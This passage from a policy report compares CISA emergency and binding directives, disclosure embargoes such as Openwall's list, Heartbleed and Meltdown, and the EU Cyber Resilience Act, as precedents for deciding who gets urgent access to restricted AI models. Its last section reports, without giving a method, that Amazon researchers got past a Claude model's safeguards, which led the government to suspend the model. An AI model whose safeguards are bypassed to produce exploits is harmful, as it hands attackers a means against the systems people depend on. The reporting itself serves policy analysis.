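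A directive goes to the head of a federal agency and can also cover systems that contractors run for the agency. It does not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems. CISA can only urge hospitals and power companies to follow it.

Congress let CISA use a wide range of measures on a narrow set of systems. The Secretary may order "any lawful action" in the operation of a system, such as installing a fix, handing over logs or disconnecting a device. The order must be meant to protect the agency's information or address identified risks in its systems.

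The same subsection imposes several duties:

- Before using the power, the Secretary must set procedures for it together with the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), consulting federal contractors where appropriate. The procedures must include thresholds and other criteria, protections for privacy and civil liberties, and a way to notify third parties who may be affected.
- Each directive must give its reasons and its duration.
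- The Secretary must choose the least intrusive means possible in the circumstances and keep the directive as short as practicable.
- As soon as a directive goes out, the Secretary must notify OMB and the head of every affected agency.
- If a directive implements standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Secretary must consult that institute.
- By 1 February each year, the Secretary must report to Congress on the specific actions taken.

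Section 3553 gives agencies no hearing or appeal. An agency that objects can still complain to the White House, because the Secretary exercises the power subject to the President's direction. The section gives no similar option to a software maker whose product CISA orders agencies to disconnect.

If a threat is imminent and a directive probably wouldn't work in time, the Secretary may use the government's own intrusion detection and prevention tools to protect agency systems. The conditions are stricter than for a directive. The Secretary must decide personally, find that the threat outweighs the likely harm, and tell the agency's head and chief information officer beforehand. Congressional committees must receive the reasons within seven days. Even this power, the fastest in the section, requires advance notice, but the statute sets no minimum period, so a phone call a few minutes earlier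 might be enough.

### The slower kind of directive

CISA also issues binding operational directives, which set lasting rules for the same agencies. Past directives listed in CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* dealt with email security, device inventories and policies for receiving reports of flaws.

| | Emergency directive | Binding operational directive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Respond to a substantial threat to an agency | Put OMB's security policies into practice, including against urgent risks |
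| Role of OMB | Helps set the procedures in advance; receives immediate notice of each directive | The Secretary consults it; it can revise or repeal a directive that departs from its policies |
| Duration | Stated in the directive, and as short as practicable | No limit in section 3553 |
| Time to comply | One or two days for the first steps in the two Cisco cases below | Up to 180 days to adapt, in the newest example |

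Section 3553 doesn't require public consultation for emergency directives or binding operational directives. CISA can therefore write even a binding operational directive, the slower of the two, much faster than a rule such as the one on incident reporting. Most of the time goes to agencies making the required changes.

### Two days in February 2026

Cisco's SD-WAN products manage the network connections between an organisation's sites. In February 2026 attackers were exploiting flaws in them on federal civilian networks, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Sends Emergency Directive to Mitigate Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to water utilities. One flaw had the highest possible severity score and could give someone without a login an administrator's powers. The response then ran as follows, in Washington time:

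- **Wednesday 25 February.** CISA issued the directive. On the same day it published a guide to finding the intruders, written with the US National Security Agency and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.
- **Wednesday, 5:55 p.m.** FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, emailed every cloud provider in its marketplace. The text of the email, in FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026), warns providers that "This is NOT a test" and lists seven steps in order. Even providers without any affected system had to complete a form.
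- **Thursday, 11:59 p.m.** Agencies had to send CISA a first inventory of their affected systems.
- **Friday, 5 p.m.** Agencies had to have installed Cisco's fixes for two vulnerabilities. Cloud providers faced the same deadline, 47 hours after the email, for installing the fixes and reporting back.

The five-country guide was ready on the first day, so CISA had probably been working on the case for some time before it told the agencies. MeriTalk (2026) quotes CISA's acting director as crediting international partners and CISA's forensic analysis. CISA evidently consulted others before acting, but only a small group of specialists.

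DHS had been without funding since 14 February, and some of CISA's staff were working without pay. CISA still issued the directive, since it already had the power and the procedure to do so.

Before it knew how far the intruders had got, CISA ordered agencies to collect evidence, search for signs of a break-in and rebuild systems where an intruder had gained full control. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* (2026) read the demand for evidence as a sign that CISA was still working out the scope of the attacks. On 11 March, two weeks after issuing the directive, CISA (2026) added new actions and another reporting duty. The last reporting deadline was 23 March, almost a month after the directive.

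The directive on Cisco firewalls, issued on 25 September 2025, was faster and harsher. An advanced attacker was using zero-days to gain access that could survive restarts and upgrades, so a fix alone might leave the intruder inside. CISA (2025) told agencies to account for all affected devices, collect forensic data and check for intrusions with its tools. Agencies had until the end of the next day to upgrade the devices they were keeping and disconnect those the manufacturer no longer supported.

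That emergency also lasted much longer than its first deadline. Seven months later CISA reissued the directive with new actions, and on 23 April FedRAMP (2026) gave cloud providers six days to complete them and report. In both cases CISA issued a first order with a short deadline while its knowledge was incomplete, then revised the order as it learned more.

### How directives end

In January 2026 CISA retired ten emergency directives, the most it had ever closed at one time. According to the announcement, reproduced in HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026), seven were redundant because the vulnerabilities they covered were by then in the KEV catalogue, and a standing directive already required agencies to fix them. The other three concerned tampering with the internet's address system, the compromise of SolarWinds software and the theft of Microsoft corporate email. CISA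 judged that these had achieved their aims and that changes in practice had made them obsolete.

The statute calls for the shortest practicable period, but five of the ten directives were more than five years old, the oldest dating from January 2019. The KEV catalogue opened in November 2021, so some of the seven may have duplicated it for as long as four years.

Leaving these orders in force probably did little harm, because an agency loses nothing once it has installed the fix. But users of a suspended AI model are worse off every day until someone ends the suspension. A duty to keep an emergency measure short is therefore weaker than a fixed expiry date, at least where nobody has a strong reason to ask for a review.

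### The three-day deadline

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells agencies how quickly to fix every vulnerability, without a new order for each one. It replaced two older directives, including the one that had created the KEV catalogue, but kept the catalogue itself. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four questions:

1. Can someone reach the vulnerable system from outside, for example over the internet?
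2. Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the exploitation?
4. Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

The three-day deadline applies to flaws that meet at least three of the four criteria, although most news reports described it as applying to those that meet all four. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, gave the three-criteria rule in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, and CISA's deadline table in InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* matches it.

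| Criteria met | Time to fix |
|---|---|
| All four | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Any three | 3 days, in some cases plus a check for intruders |
| Two | 14 days in several combinations |
| Automation and total control only | 60 days |
| Lowest-risk combinations | The next major upgrade of the system |

The check matters because a fix usually doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's recommended schedule, which starts when a flaw enters the KEV catalogue. Within 2 hours, an agency determines whether it is affected and calls in its response team. Within 24 hours, it saves evidence that a restart would erase, installs critical fixes and starts isolating affected systems. It analyses the evidence on the second day and completes a report by the end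 of the third.

Deadlines can also change, because they depend partly on whether a system is connected to the internet. An agency that can't install a fix straight away can quickly protect the system by taking it off the internet, which may also give the agency more time.

The React flaw of December 2025 would probably have met all four criteria. A three-day deadline is very fast for a government but too slow to protect the first victims of such a flaw. Counted from CISA's listing, it would have expired on 8 December, three days after the first break-in on the Japanese server.

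### A standing rule in use

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, caused alarm around the world. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA added them to the KEV catalogue on the evening of Monday 26 October and that civilian agencies had to fix them by Thursday. CISA did not need to write an emergency directive, because a listing was enough to set a deadline.

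The public evidence for the listing was thin. CISA counts attempted as well as successful exploitation, and it declined to describe what it had seen. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks had reported successful exploitation and then retracted their claims, although several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by the Sunday before the listing.

A low standard of proof makes sense here because a needless update creates some work for an agency and perhaps a short outage. The same standard would be harder to defend if it led to a hospital losing access to a model during a repair.

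### Time to adapt, and a way out

Agencies had to update their policies immediately and their working procedures within 60 days. They have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines and label every system that outsiders can reach.

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA discussed with a few agencies beforehand whether the deadlines were workable. At one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. CISA consulted only a few of the agencies that would have to comply, but it tested the rule on real data.

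FedRAMP had consulted more widely and earlier. It had published similar rules for cloud providers in August 2025 and tried out a version from February to May 2026. It had planned to make them compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the compulsory date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that miss that deadline can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a correction plan visible to all agencies, and will then lose it. The consultation and trial probably made it much easier to bring the date forward by almost six months.

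An agency that has severe difficulty with a particular fix is supposed to contact CISA. Wiley Rein describes this route in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) and points out that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no fix, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed. An emergency directive is still useful in these cases because CISA can order agencies to disconnect a product or watch it more closely until a fix arrives.

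FedRAMP's rules are more flexible. A cloud provider does not have to fully repair a flaw by the deadline if it has reduced the risk enough that nobody can reach the flaw from the internet or automate an attack on it.

CISA will reconsider the deadlines every fiscal year. It will also report annually on agencies' progress to the homeland security secretary, OMB and the national cyber director.

### Can agencies meet the deadline?

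Butera said they could, and that CISA had rejected a 24-hour limit for this reason. Wiley Rein's lawyers called the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could manage three days and expected such deadlines to come up often. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026) also reports his warning that overly aggressive deadlines can overwhelm IT teams and make them worse at setting priorities.

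Beardsley's expectation and CISA's 1% are compatible, because a small share of flaws can still mean an urgent repair every week. If an agency had 20,000 unfixed flaws across its machines, 1% would be 200, and new ones would keep arriving.

Data on compliance is poor. CISA stated in January that agencies had carried out the actions in the retired directives or that its standing rules now covered them, but it gave no completion rates or dates. Organisations in general took a median of 43 days in 2025 to fix a KEV-listed flaw completely, according to Verizon data quoted by CyberScoop. That figure is not specific to federal agencies, and most organisations had no legal duty to hurry, but it suggests how large a change three days would be. The new deadlines take effect on 7 December, so there can't be a full record of compliance with them before then.

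CISA has also had an incomplete view of compliance. According to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), many agencies had blocked the internet addresses from which CISA scans their systems. The June directive requires them to lift the blocks immediately. Until they do, CISA relies more on agencies' own reports, which omit any servers the agencies have overlooked.

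### Orders to agencies and access for outsiders

For every numbered vulnerability, CISA publishes the answers to three of its four questions, so an agency only has to check whether its own system is exposed. Finding the deadline in the table then takes minutes. A developer running an access programme could prepare in a similar way, by deciding in advance what an organisation under attack must show and which level of access it would get.

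The information a developer needs is harder to collect, though, because the developer has to verify each applicant separately and an attacker has good reason to pose as a hospital. CISA can establish a fact about a vulnerability once, since it is the same for every agency, and it already knows which agencies it is addressing when it issues a directive.

The harm from a mistake also differs. If CISA asks for too much, agencies waste time or suffer an outage, but CISA can amend the order, as it did in both Cisco cases. A developer that has approved an impostor can't correct the mistake so easily.

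CISA also has nothing to ration, because every agency with an affected system gets the same order and none has to show that it deserves protection more than another. The directives therefore provide no precedent for ranking applicants, explaining refusals or hearing appeals, which are the hardest parts of an access decision.

CISA's emergency directives are a better guide to how a developer could give urgent instructions to organisations it has already approved. If attackers steal the keys these organisations use to access a model, the developer knows whom to contact and can tell all of them to replace the keys by the next evening. It can explain why in the same message and add further steps later.

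An order addressed only to agencies can still harm third parties. In September 2017 a binding operational directive required agencies to remove products made by the Russian security company Kaspersky. In December 2019 Congress amended section 3553 to clarify that the section does not require the Secretary to notify a private company before issuing such a directive. For emergency directives, the Secretary's procedures must provide for notice to affected third parties, but the statute does not explicitly require notice before the directive is issued.

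## How do disclosure embargoes decide who is told first?

Unlike CISA, the organisers of a disclosure embargo have to choose whom to protect first. A few people decide, often within days and in secret, who learns of a dangerous flaw early enough to prepare for it. This makes the embargo the closest established precedent for an access decision. The quickest embargoes work because the organisers decided long beforehand whom to trust. When nobody had decided this in advance, the warning has tended to go to people with the right contacts.

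### The Linux distributions' private list

Linux is an open-source operating system that organisations such as Red Hat, SUSE and Debian package in their own versions, called distributions. When someone finds a flaw in the shared code, each distribution has to prepare its own update. Openwall, an open-source security project, therefore runs a private mailing list that gives the distributions' security staff advance warning. (A second list, under the same rules, also includes other Unix-like systems.)

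Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days, counted from the first message to the list. Openwall prefers less than 7 days and regards one day as a reasonable minimum, though a few hours' notice may help in extreme cases. The person reporting the flaw proposes the publication date and, on that date, must post enough detail on a public list for everyone else to fix the flaw. Reporters who shared an exploit may hold it back, but Openwall encourages them to publish it within another 30 days.

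Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their distribution's users. They may not tell customers or colleagues outside their team, or ship an unexplained fix. In rare extreme cases, they may protect the few systems most critical to their users' security. A member that leaks information must tell the reporter and the list at once, investigate, and report how far it spread.

Openwall lists nine criteria for membership. Several are basic: a distribution must be actively maintained, have users outside its own organisation, follow the public security discussions, accept the rules, handle encrypted email and take on some of the list's work. The other three are more selective:

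- The distribution needs a public record, at least a year long, of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw's publication.
- If it merely rebuilds another distribution, it has to show convincingly that membership would let it release fixes sooner.
- Someone already on the list, or an unaffiliated person with years of activity on the public list, must vouch for one of its staff.

The first two criteria test whether the applicant would use early notice to release fixes sooner. A distribution that takes months to release an update gains almost nothing from a week's notice, and telling it adds another possible source of leaks. A developer of a restricted AI model could ask applicants for similar evidence.

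Vouching is an easy way to keep out impostors, but it favours people the members already know. Openwall limits this problem by discussing membership requests in public, where anyone can read the objections. The discussion can take weeks without delaying a fix, because it isn't about any particular flaw. When a flaw turns up, the reporter reaches every member with one email.

In the first ten months of 2026, the list handled 139 embargoes, lasting a median of 6.7 days. Openwall publishes the planned and actual dates, so anyone can see when an embargo overran. One flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, stayed off the public list for almost 50 days. Some of the other long cases are less serious than their length suggests. Details of a flaw in the text tool GNU sed appeared elsewhere after 11 days, and only the required message to the public list was late. The longest case,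 at 58 days, ended with a public post dismissing the report as "AI slop".

### Other organisations' rules

The Linux kernel's developers have their own security team and rules. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* allows them to hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only for testing and coordinated releases. The table compares these arrangements with CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*. CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

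| Organisation | Time limit | Who learns early | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openwall's list | 14 days from the first message | Distributions already admitted to the list | Enough detail to fix the flaw; exploit code may follow later |
| Linux kernel security team | 7 days from a finished fix, exceptionally 14 | Maintainers and trusted people who help with the fix | The fix; the report and discussion stay confidential |
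| CERT/CC | 45 days from the report, with or without a fix | Vendors, experts, sponsors and threatened critical infrastructure, as CERT/CC chooses | A note on the flaw, including vendors' statements |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw | By default, only the vendor | Technical details 30 days after a timely fix, otherwise at the deadline |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days from the vendor's response | The vendor; its own customers may get protective filters | An advisory, and a planned summary of its contact with the vendor |

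CERT/CC can bring forward or delay publication, for example when attackers are already exploiting a flaw or when the repair requires changing a technical standard. It also has the widest choice of recipients, since it may tell anyone it trusts who can help with a solution, as well as critical infrastructure operators it believes are at risk. This could get a warning to a power company before an attack, but the policy has no detailed criteria a company could use to show that CERT/CC should have told it.

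Project Zero normally refuses to tell anyone except the vendor about a flaw, even organisations it affects. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that sharing reports under embargo had increased the risk of leaks, slowed fixes and led to inconsistent choices about whom to include. Google's other teams normally don't see the reports early either, unless the flaw is in Google's own software. By contrast, the Zero Day Initiative belongs to a security company, TrendAI, whose paying customers may get a head start by receiving protection on the day the vendor learns of the flaw.

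The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking. With 10 recipients, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 50, it is about 39%. An organiser might therefore leave out even a trustworthy company.

Many products contain code from other vendors, and companies left out of an embargo may not know that a fix for that code is on its way. To reduce this problem, Project Zero has since July 2025 announced, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product it concerns and when the 90-day deadline expires. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, writes that the announcements contain no technical details that would help an attacker find the flaw. They may bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose code nobody else uses, but Project Zero considers such vendors a minority.

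Fixed deadlines also put pressure on vendors. Google's researchers used to let vendors choose the publication date, and many fixes took over six months. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within Project Zero's 90-day deadline and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a fix. Vendors might have become faster anyway, but they evidently could meet a deadline in nearly all cases.

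### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Slashdot's *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed* (2014) summarises a newspaper's reconstruction of who knew when:

- Google found the flaw on or before 21 March 2014 and told OpenSSL on 1 April.
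- Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found it independently late on 3 April.
- Early on 7 April, Red Hat told SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and AltLinux. The flaw became public a few hours later.

Red Hat had planned for publication on 9 April and first sent an email with few details. Ubuntu, Gentoo and Chromium replied to ask for more, but the Red Hat employee handling the replies was in India and had gone to bed. By the time he woke up, OpenSSL had learned of Codenomicon's discovery, and it published the flaw that day.

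Advance notice was just as uneven among large companies. Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* reports that Facebook and the network companies Akamai and CloudFlare knew about the bug before it was made public, while Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco and Australia's national computer emergency team did not. Red Hat found out through its connections at OpenSSL. According to eWeek, security teams would normally have used a closed list so that many vendors could have fixes ready at the same time.

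No obvious criterion would have put CloudFlare ahead of Amazon or Cisco, whose customers also depended on the fix. There was little time to choose carefully once a second finder had appeared, but Google had known of the flaw for at least 11 days before it told OpenSSL.

OpenSSL handled another group of flaws better two months later. It notified the distributions' private list on 2 June and published on 5 June. On the first day, Red Hat found a problem in one fix, and Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, found that a fix had broken something else. Three days' notice to a prepared group therefore improved the fixes and gave the distributions time to package them.

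### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre were processor design flaws that could let one program read another's data. Google's Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the flaws stayed secret for 216 days. Google extended its disclosure deadline for them, one of only ten extensions it had granted in 2,103 Project Zero cases.

There was good reason for the extension, since the flaws affected most computers in use and repairing them required coordinated changes to processors' built-in code, operating systems and browsers. But the people preparing these changes worked for a fairly small group of large companies. Smaller cloud providers and the developers of some operating systems, including OpenBSD, got no comparable notice. The companies had planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux kernel and began working out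 what they were for, and the news came out on 3 January.

The US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, also learned of the flaws from the public reports. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the team earlier because it had no indication that attackers were exploiting the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had meanwhile told some of its large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. A chip maker does need to test a repair with its customers, and there is no public evidence that either company passed the information on. Still, Intel chose the recipients on commercial grounds, and the US government, which had systems to protect, had no chance to argue that it should be told too.

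Because CERT/CC was excluded from the early disclosure, it wrote its first public advice without months of preparation. It recommended replacing the processor, but soon changed this to installing updates, which was far more realistic.

Openwall's 14-day limit would not have solved this problem. *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (Solar Designer, 2023) acknowledges that two weeks may be too short for many such processor flaws. Solar Designer, who runs the list, was glad that hardly any of these flaws had been reported there, and that none had been reported more than 14 days before publication. In the same discussion, Solar Designer quotes Johannes Segitz, a former list member from SUSE, who objected that the limit leads people to share information privately first and tell the list only near the end. A strict limit keeps embargoes on the list short, but it can push the hardest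 cases into informal groups that have no published membership rules.

### Microsoft's partner programme

The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws before Microsoft publishes the fixes, so that they can prepare their products to detect attacks. In July 2025, attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, raised the suspicion that one of these companies had leaked details of the flaws.

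A researcher demonstrated the original attack at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft sent its partners information in stages from late June and released its first fixes on 8 July, but attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws on 7 July. They later bypassed the incomplete fixes and broke into servers worldwide. Microsoft attributed early attacks to three groups based in China. Several of the programme's members were also Chinese, and a 2021 regulation in China requires companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the government within 48 hours.

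Microsoft investigated a possible leak and changed the programme in August. Companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China, would no longer receive example exploit code. They would instead get a general written description when the fix became public.

Nobody has publicly established that a partner leaked the details. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves, especially as the contest had shown that a break-in was possible, or obtained the details some other way. Comparing the fix with the old code could explain the later attacks, but not attempts made the day before the fix was released.

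Microsoft's change reduced what a group of companies received because of the laws they were under, so it didn't depend on identifying a culprit. Anthropic uses a similar rule when it excludes companies under Chinese control. Such a rule is quick to apply, and it removes the danger even if an honest company has no lawful way to refuse its government. But it lowers protection for the customers of companies that did nothing wrong, and those companies can't regain their place by keeping a clean record. The loss is smaller than under a complete exclusion because Microsoft's partners still receive a description when the fix comes out.

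### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to notify public authorities once attackers are using a flaw. The Act covers most products that contain software or connect to a network, and its reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) sets out the schedule: a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available.

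The EU's reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. A company that receives a private report from a researcher generally doesn't have to tell the authorities, so ordinary embargoes can continue. The EU's authorities therefore mostly learn of flaws that at least one attacker already has. The Chinese regulation requires reporting even without an attack, and authorities that collect unexploited flaws hold a store of possible attacks.

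The manufacturer files its report on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A national response team receives it and must normally pass it without delay to the teams in other member states where the product is available. Article 16 of the Act lets the first team wait in exceptional circumstances, on justified cybersecurity grounds and for no longer than strictly necessary. An ongoing coordinated disclosure can be such a ground. The team must immediately tell ENISA that it is withholding the report, why, and when it expects to pass it on.

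In still rarer cases, even ENISA at first gets only general information about the product and the exploit. For this the manufacturer has to indicate one of the following:

- Attackers have apparently exploited the flaw only in the member state whose team received the report.
- Passing the report on would probably reveal information against that state's essential interests.
- Sharing the report would itself create an imminent and high security risk.

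A national team can decide in minutes to keep a report to itself, but another body knows about the decision and, in all but the rarest cases, has the reasons in writing. Companies left out of a private embargo usually get neither. This check is limited because many of the facts come from the manufacturer, and the affected users aren't told that anyone is withholding a warning.

The duty is less than three months old, so it's too early to judge how often authorities delay reports. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for a robot-security company, predicts that the schedule may be too slow once attackers automate their work, and also expects coordinated disclosure to weaken when one technique works against a whole family of devices, because fixing the first product reveals how to attack the others. The company sells automated defences, so it has an interest in these predictions, but the second doesn't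 depend on AI being very fast.

### Does AI make rediscovery more likely?

An embargo protects users only while no attacker has found the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues point out that the usual 90-day embargo is based on the assumption that discovery is scarce. They cite an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. If that rate were constant, the chance of rediscovery would be about 1.4% during a 90-day embargo and 0.2% during a 14-day one.

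Those rediscovery figures were probably too low for prominent software even before AI. Codenomicon found Heartbleed about two weeks after Google, and several research teams independently found Meltdown and Spectre. Project Zero cited frequent rediscovery by attackers as a reason for its deadlines. The 5.7% figure came from a collection of exploits that their owners had kept secret, so it may not apply to flaws that many people are looking for at once.

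The Linux kernel's developers now assume that secrecy is usually pointless when AI found the flaw. Their documentation tells anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Reporters should still keep the code that triggers the bug private unless a maintainer asks for it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, had proposed a similar rule on 6 May 2026, in a message quoted by Peisach (2026) in the mailing-list discussion *Documentation*. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* gives a second reason: reporters can't see each other's reports on a private list, so maintainers waste time on duplicates.

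This is good evidence that AI-assisted researchers find the same bugs, but the documentation gives no rate. Many of the reporters probably ran similar models over the same code, and everyone is likely to find the bugs those models find first. A flaw that only a restricted model can find may stay secret for longer. If so, the safe length of an embargo depends partly on how long the strongest models' head start lasts. The vendors in Project Glasswing could reasonably have expected that extra time in April 2026, but much less so after August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3.

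Other projects have reacted less strongly. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August 2026. The announcement (GNOME, 2026) calls the kernel's policy "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers who may feel pressed to fix a public flaw urgently. An increase in AI-generated reports prompted the new deadline, but the main argument for it predates those reports. GNOME's maintainers usually fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or not at all, so most of the 90 days protected nobody. After publication, volunteers outside a project sometimes wrote the missing fix.

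Google Project Zero has kept its 90-day limit. Its *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

Embargoes on the distributions' list haven't become clearly shorter either. The median was 7.0 days in the first seven months of 2025, according to Openwall, compared with 6.7 days for January to October 2026. Meanwhile, the number of reports rose from 40 in the first half of 2025 to 69 in the first half of 2026. The medians for September and October 2026 were lower, at 2.1 and 5.0 days, but September had only nine reports, and some projects routinely give just a day or two of notice. Because the list's embargoes already lasted only about a week, there was less reason to shorten them than there was for a project with three-month embargoes.

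### Embargoes that failed in 2026

Averages hide the few embargoes that collapsed. In May 2026 two planned embargoes on Linux kernel flaws each ended within four hours.

The first concerned two flaws, together called Dirty Frag, that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux system. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* reports that Hyunwoo Kim told the kernel's maintainers privately on 29 and 30 April and also posted fixes to a public developers' list. According to a timeline by the security site Reconix, another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim. On 7 May Kim told the distributions' private list, with an embargo until 12 May. Someone else published an exploit for one of the flaws the same day, and Kim released everything after the distributions agreed. One of the flaws still had no fix when Help Net Security published its article.

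At least one of the public exploits did not come from the list, although this looked like a leak from it. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) describes building the exploit from the public fix after a well-known security researcher had pointed out what the fix was for. SiCk reports having had no contact with anyone taking part in the embargo, not knowing the planned publication date and not having seen Kim's description or exploit. This is the exploit publisher's own account, but it is plausible because everything needed was public. An embargo cannot keep a flaw secret if anyone can read the code that reveals it. Openwall's rules generally treat a flaw as public once its fix is public, with exceptions for some kernel flaws, and Project Zero takes a similar view.

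*Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, a forum discussion that quotes Kim's timeline, shows that the organisers had agreed in advance to publish the exploit if a third party did so first. When that happened, they didn't have to negotiate a new rule, and the distributions' users learned of both flaws about four hours after the embargo began.

A week later a researcher reported a flaw in the kernel's checks on which programs may inspect others. Disclosure was planned for 20 May, but the plan changed to "now", and the details were public within three and a half hours. Openwall's table doesn't give the reason.

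The distributions seem to have had no embargo for Copy Fail, another kernel flaw that gave an ordinary user full control. UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability Copy Fail* (2026) dates the private report to 23 March, the fix in the kernel to 1 April and publication to 29 April. A working exploit was public within 24 hours, and there were reports of attacks by 30 April. Openwall's table has no entry for Copy Fail, and CERT/CC (2026) records notifying SUSE, NixOS and the network-equipment maker Arista only on 6 May, though they may well have heard of the flaw through other channels before then. The distributions' list could have given distributions up to two weeks to prepare, but nobody appears to have used it.

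None of these cases shows that AI broke an embargo. The kernel's developers tell reporters to contact the distributions only after the maintainers have accepted a fix, so the fix is often already public when the distributions hear about the flaw. AI makes this delay more dangerous because a model can now cheaply turn a public fix into an exploit.

### An embargo ends by itself

An embargo differs from an access decision mainly in that it has an end date. A distribution that Openwall has refused to admit still gets the details within about two weeks, and usually sooner, without having to appeal. The early recipients can't keep their advantage by arguing that the others aren't ready. If a developer refuses a hospital access to an AI model, the hospital may go without it for as long as the refusal stands. The Glasswing members' head start shrank because Z.ai planned to release a comparable model,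 not because Anthropic had promised to include everyone by a certain day.

A developer can't copy the 14-day rule directly, because a model can still find new flaws after its users have fixed the old ones. Publishing a single flaw eventually does more good than harm, since the flaw loses most of its danger once users have installed the fix. Someone wrongly sent an embargo notice learns of only one flaw or a few related ones, but an impostor with access to a model can keep producing exploits until someone notices. Access programmes therefore have reason to check applicants more thoroughly than a mailing list that relies on a colleague's word.

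Openwall is stricter than access programmes in that its members may not use a warning to protect their own customers before everyone else, except in the rare cases mentioned earlier. Companies in an access programme may search their own products first. This benefits their users, but it also benefits the companies, because competitors without the model find their own flaws more slowly. A company wrongly excluded from an access programme can therefore be left at a commercial disadvantage, and its exclusion can last longer than one from an embargo.

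## What happened when two AI models were suspended overnight?

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline without setting an end date, unlike an embargo, whose members know in advance when it will end. Officials issued the order about a day after hearing of a problem and withdrew it 18 days later. They had reason to hurry, because they believed that users could bypass the safeguards of a model on general sale. But they gave Anthropic no written evidence before the shutdown, and the company's later tests indicated that weaker models could do the same things.

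### The order of events

As with their later versions, Fable 5 was the filtered model on general sale, and Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer filters. Only a few Project Glasswing partners had Mythos 5. All times are Washington time.

- **Tuesday 9 June.** Anthropic released both models. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Fable 5's safeguards.
- **Thursday 11 June.** Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way past those safeguards. Jassy had first mentioned it on a White House call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*.
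- **Friday 12 June, about 1 p.m.** Officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
- **Friday, 5:21 p.m.** Anthropic received a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence.
- **Friday, about 10 p.m.** Both models were offline for everyone, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.
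- **Monday 15 June.** Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.
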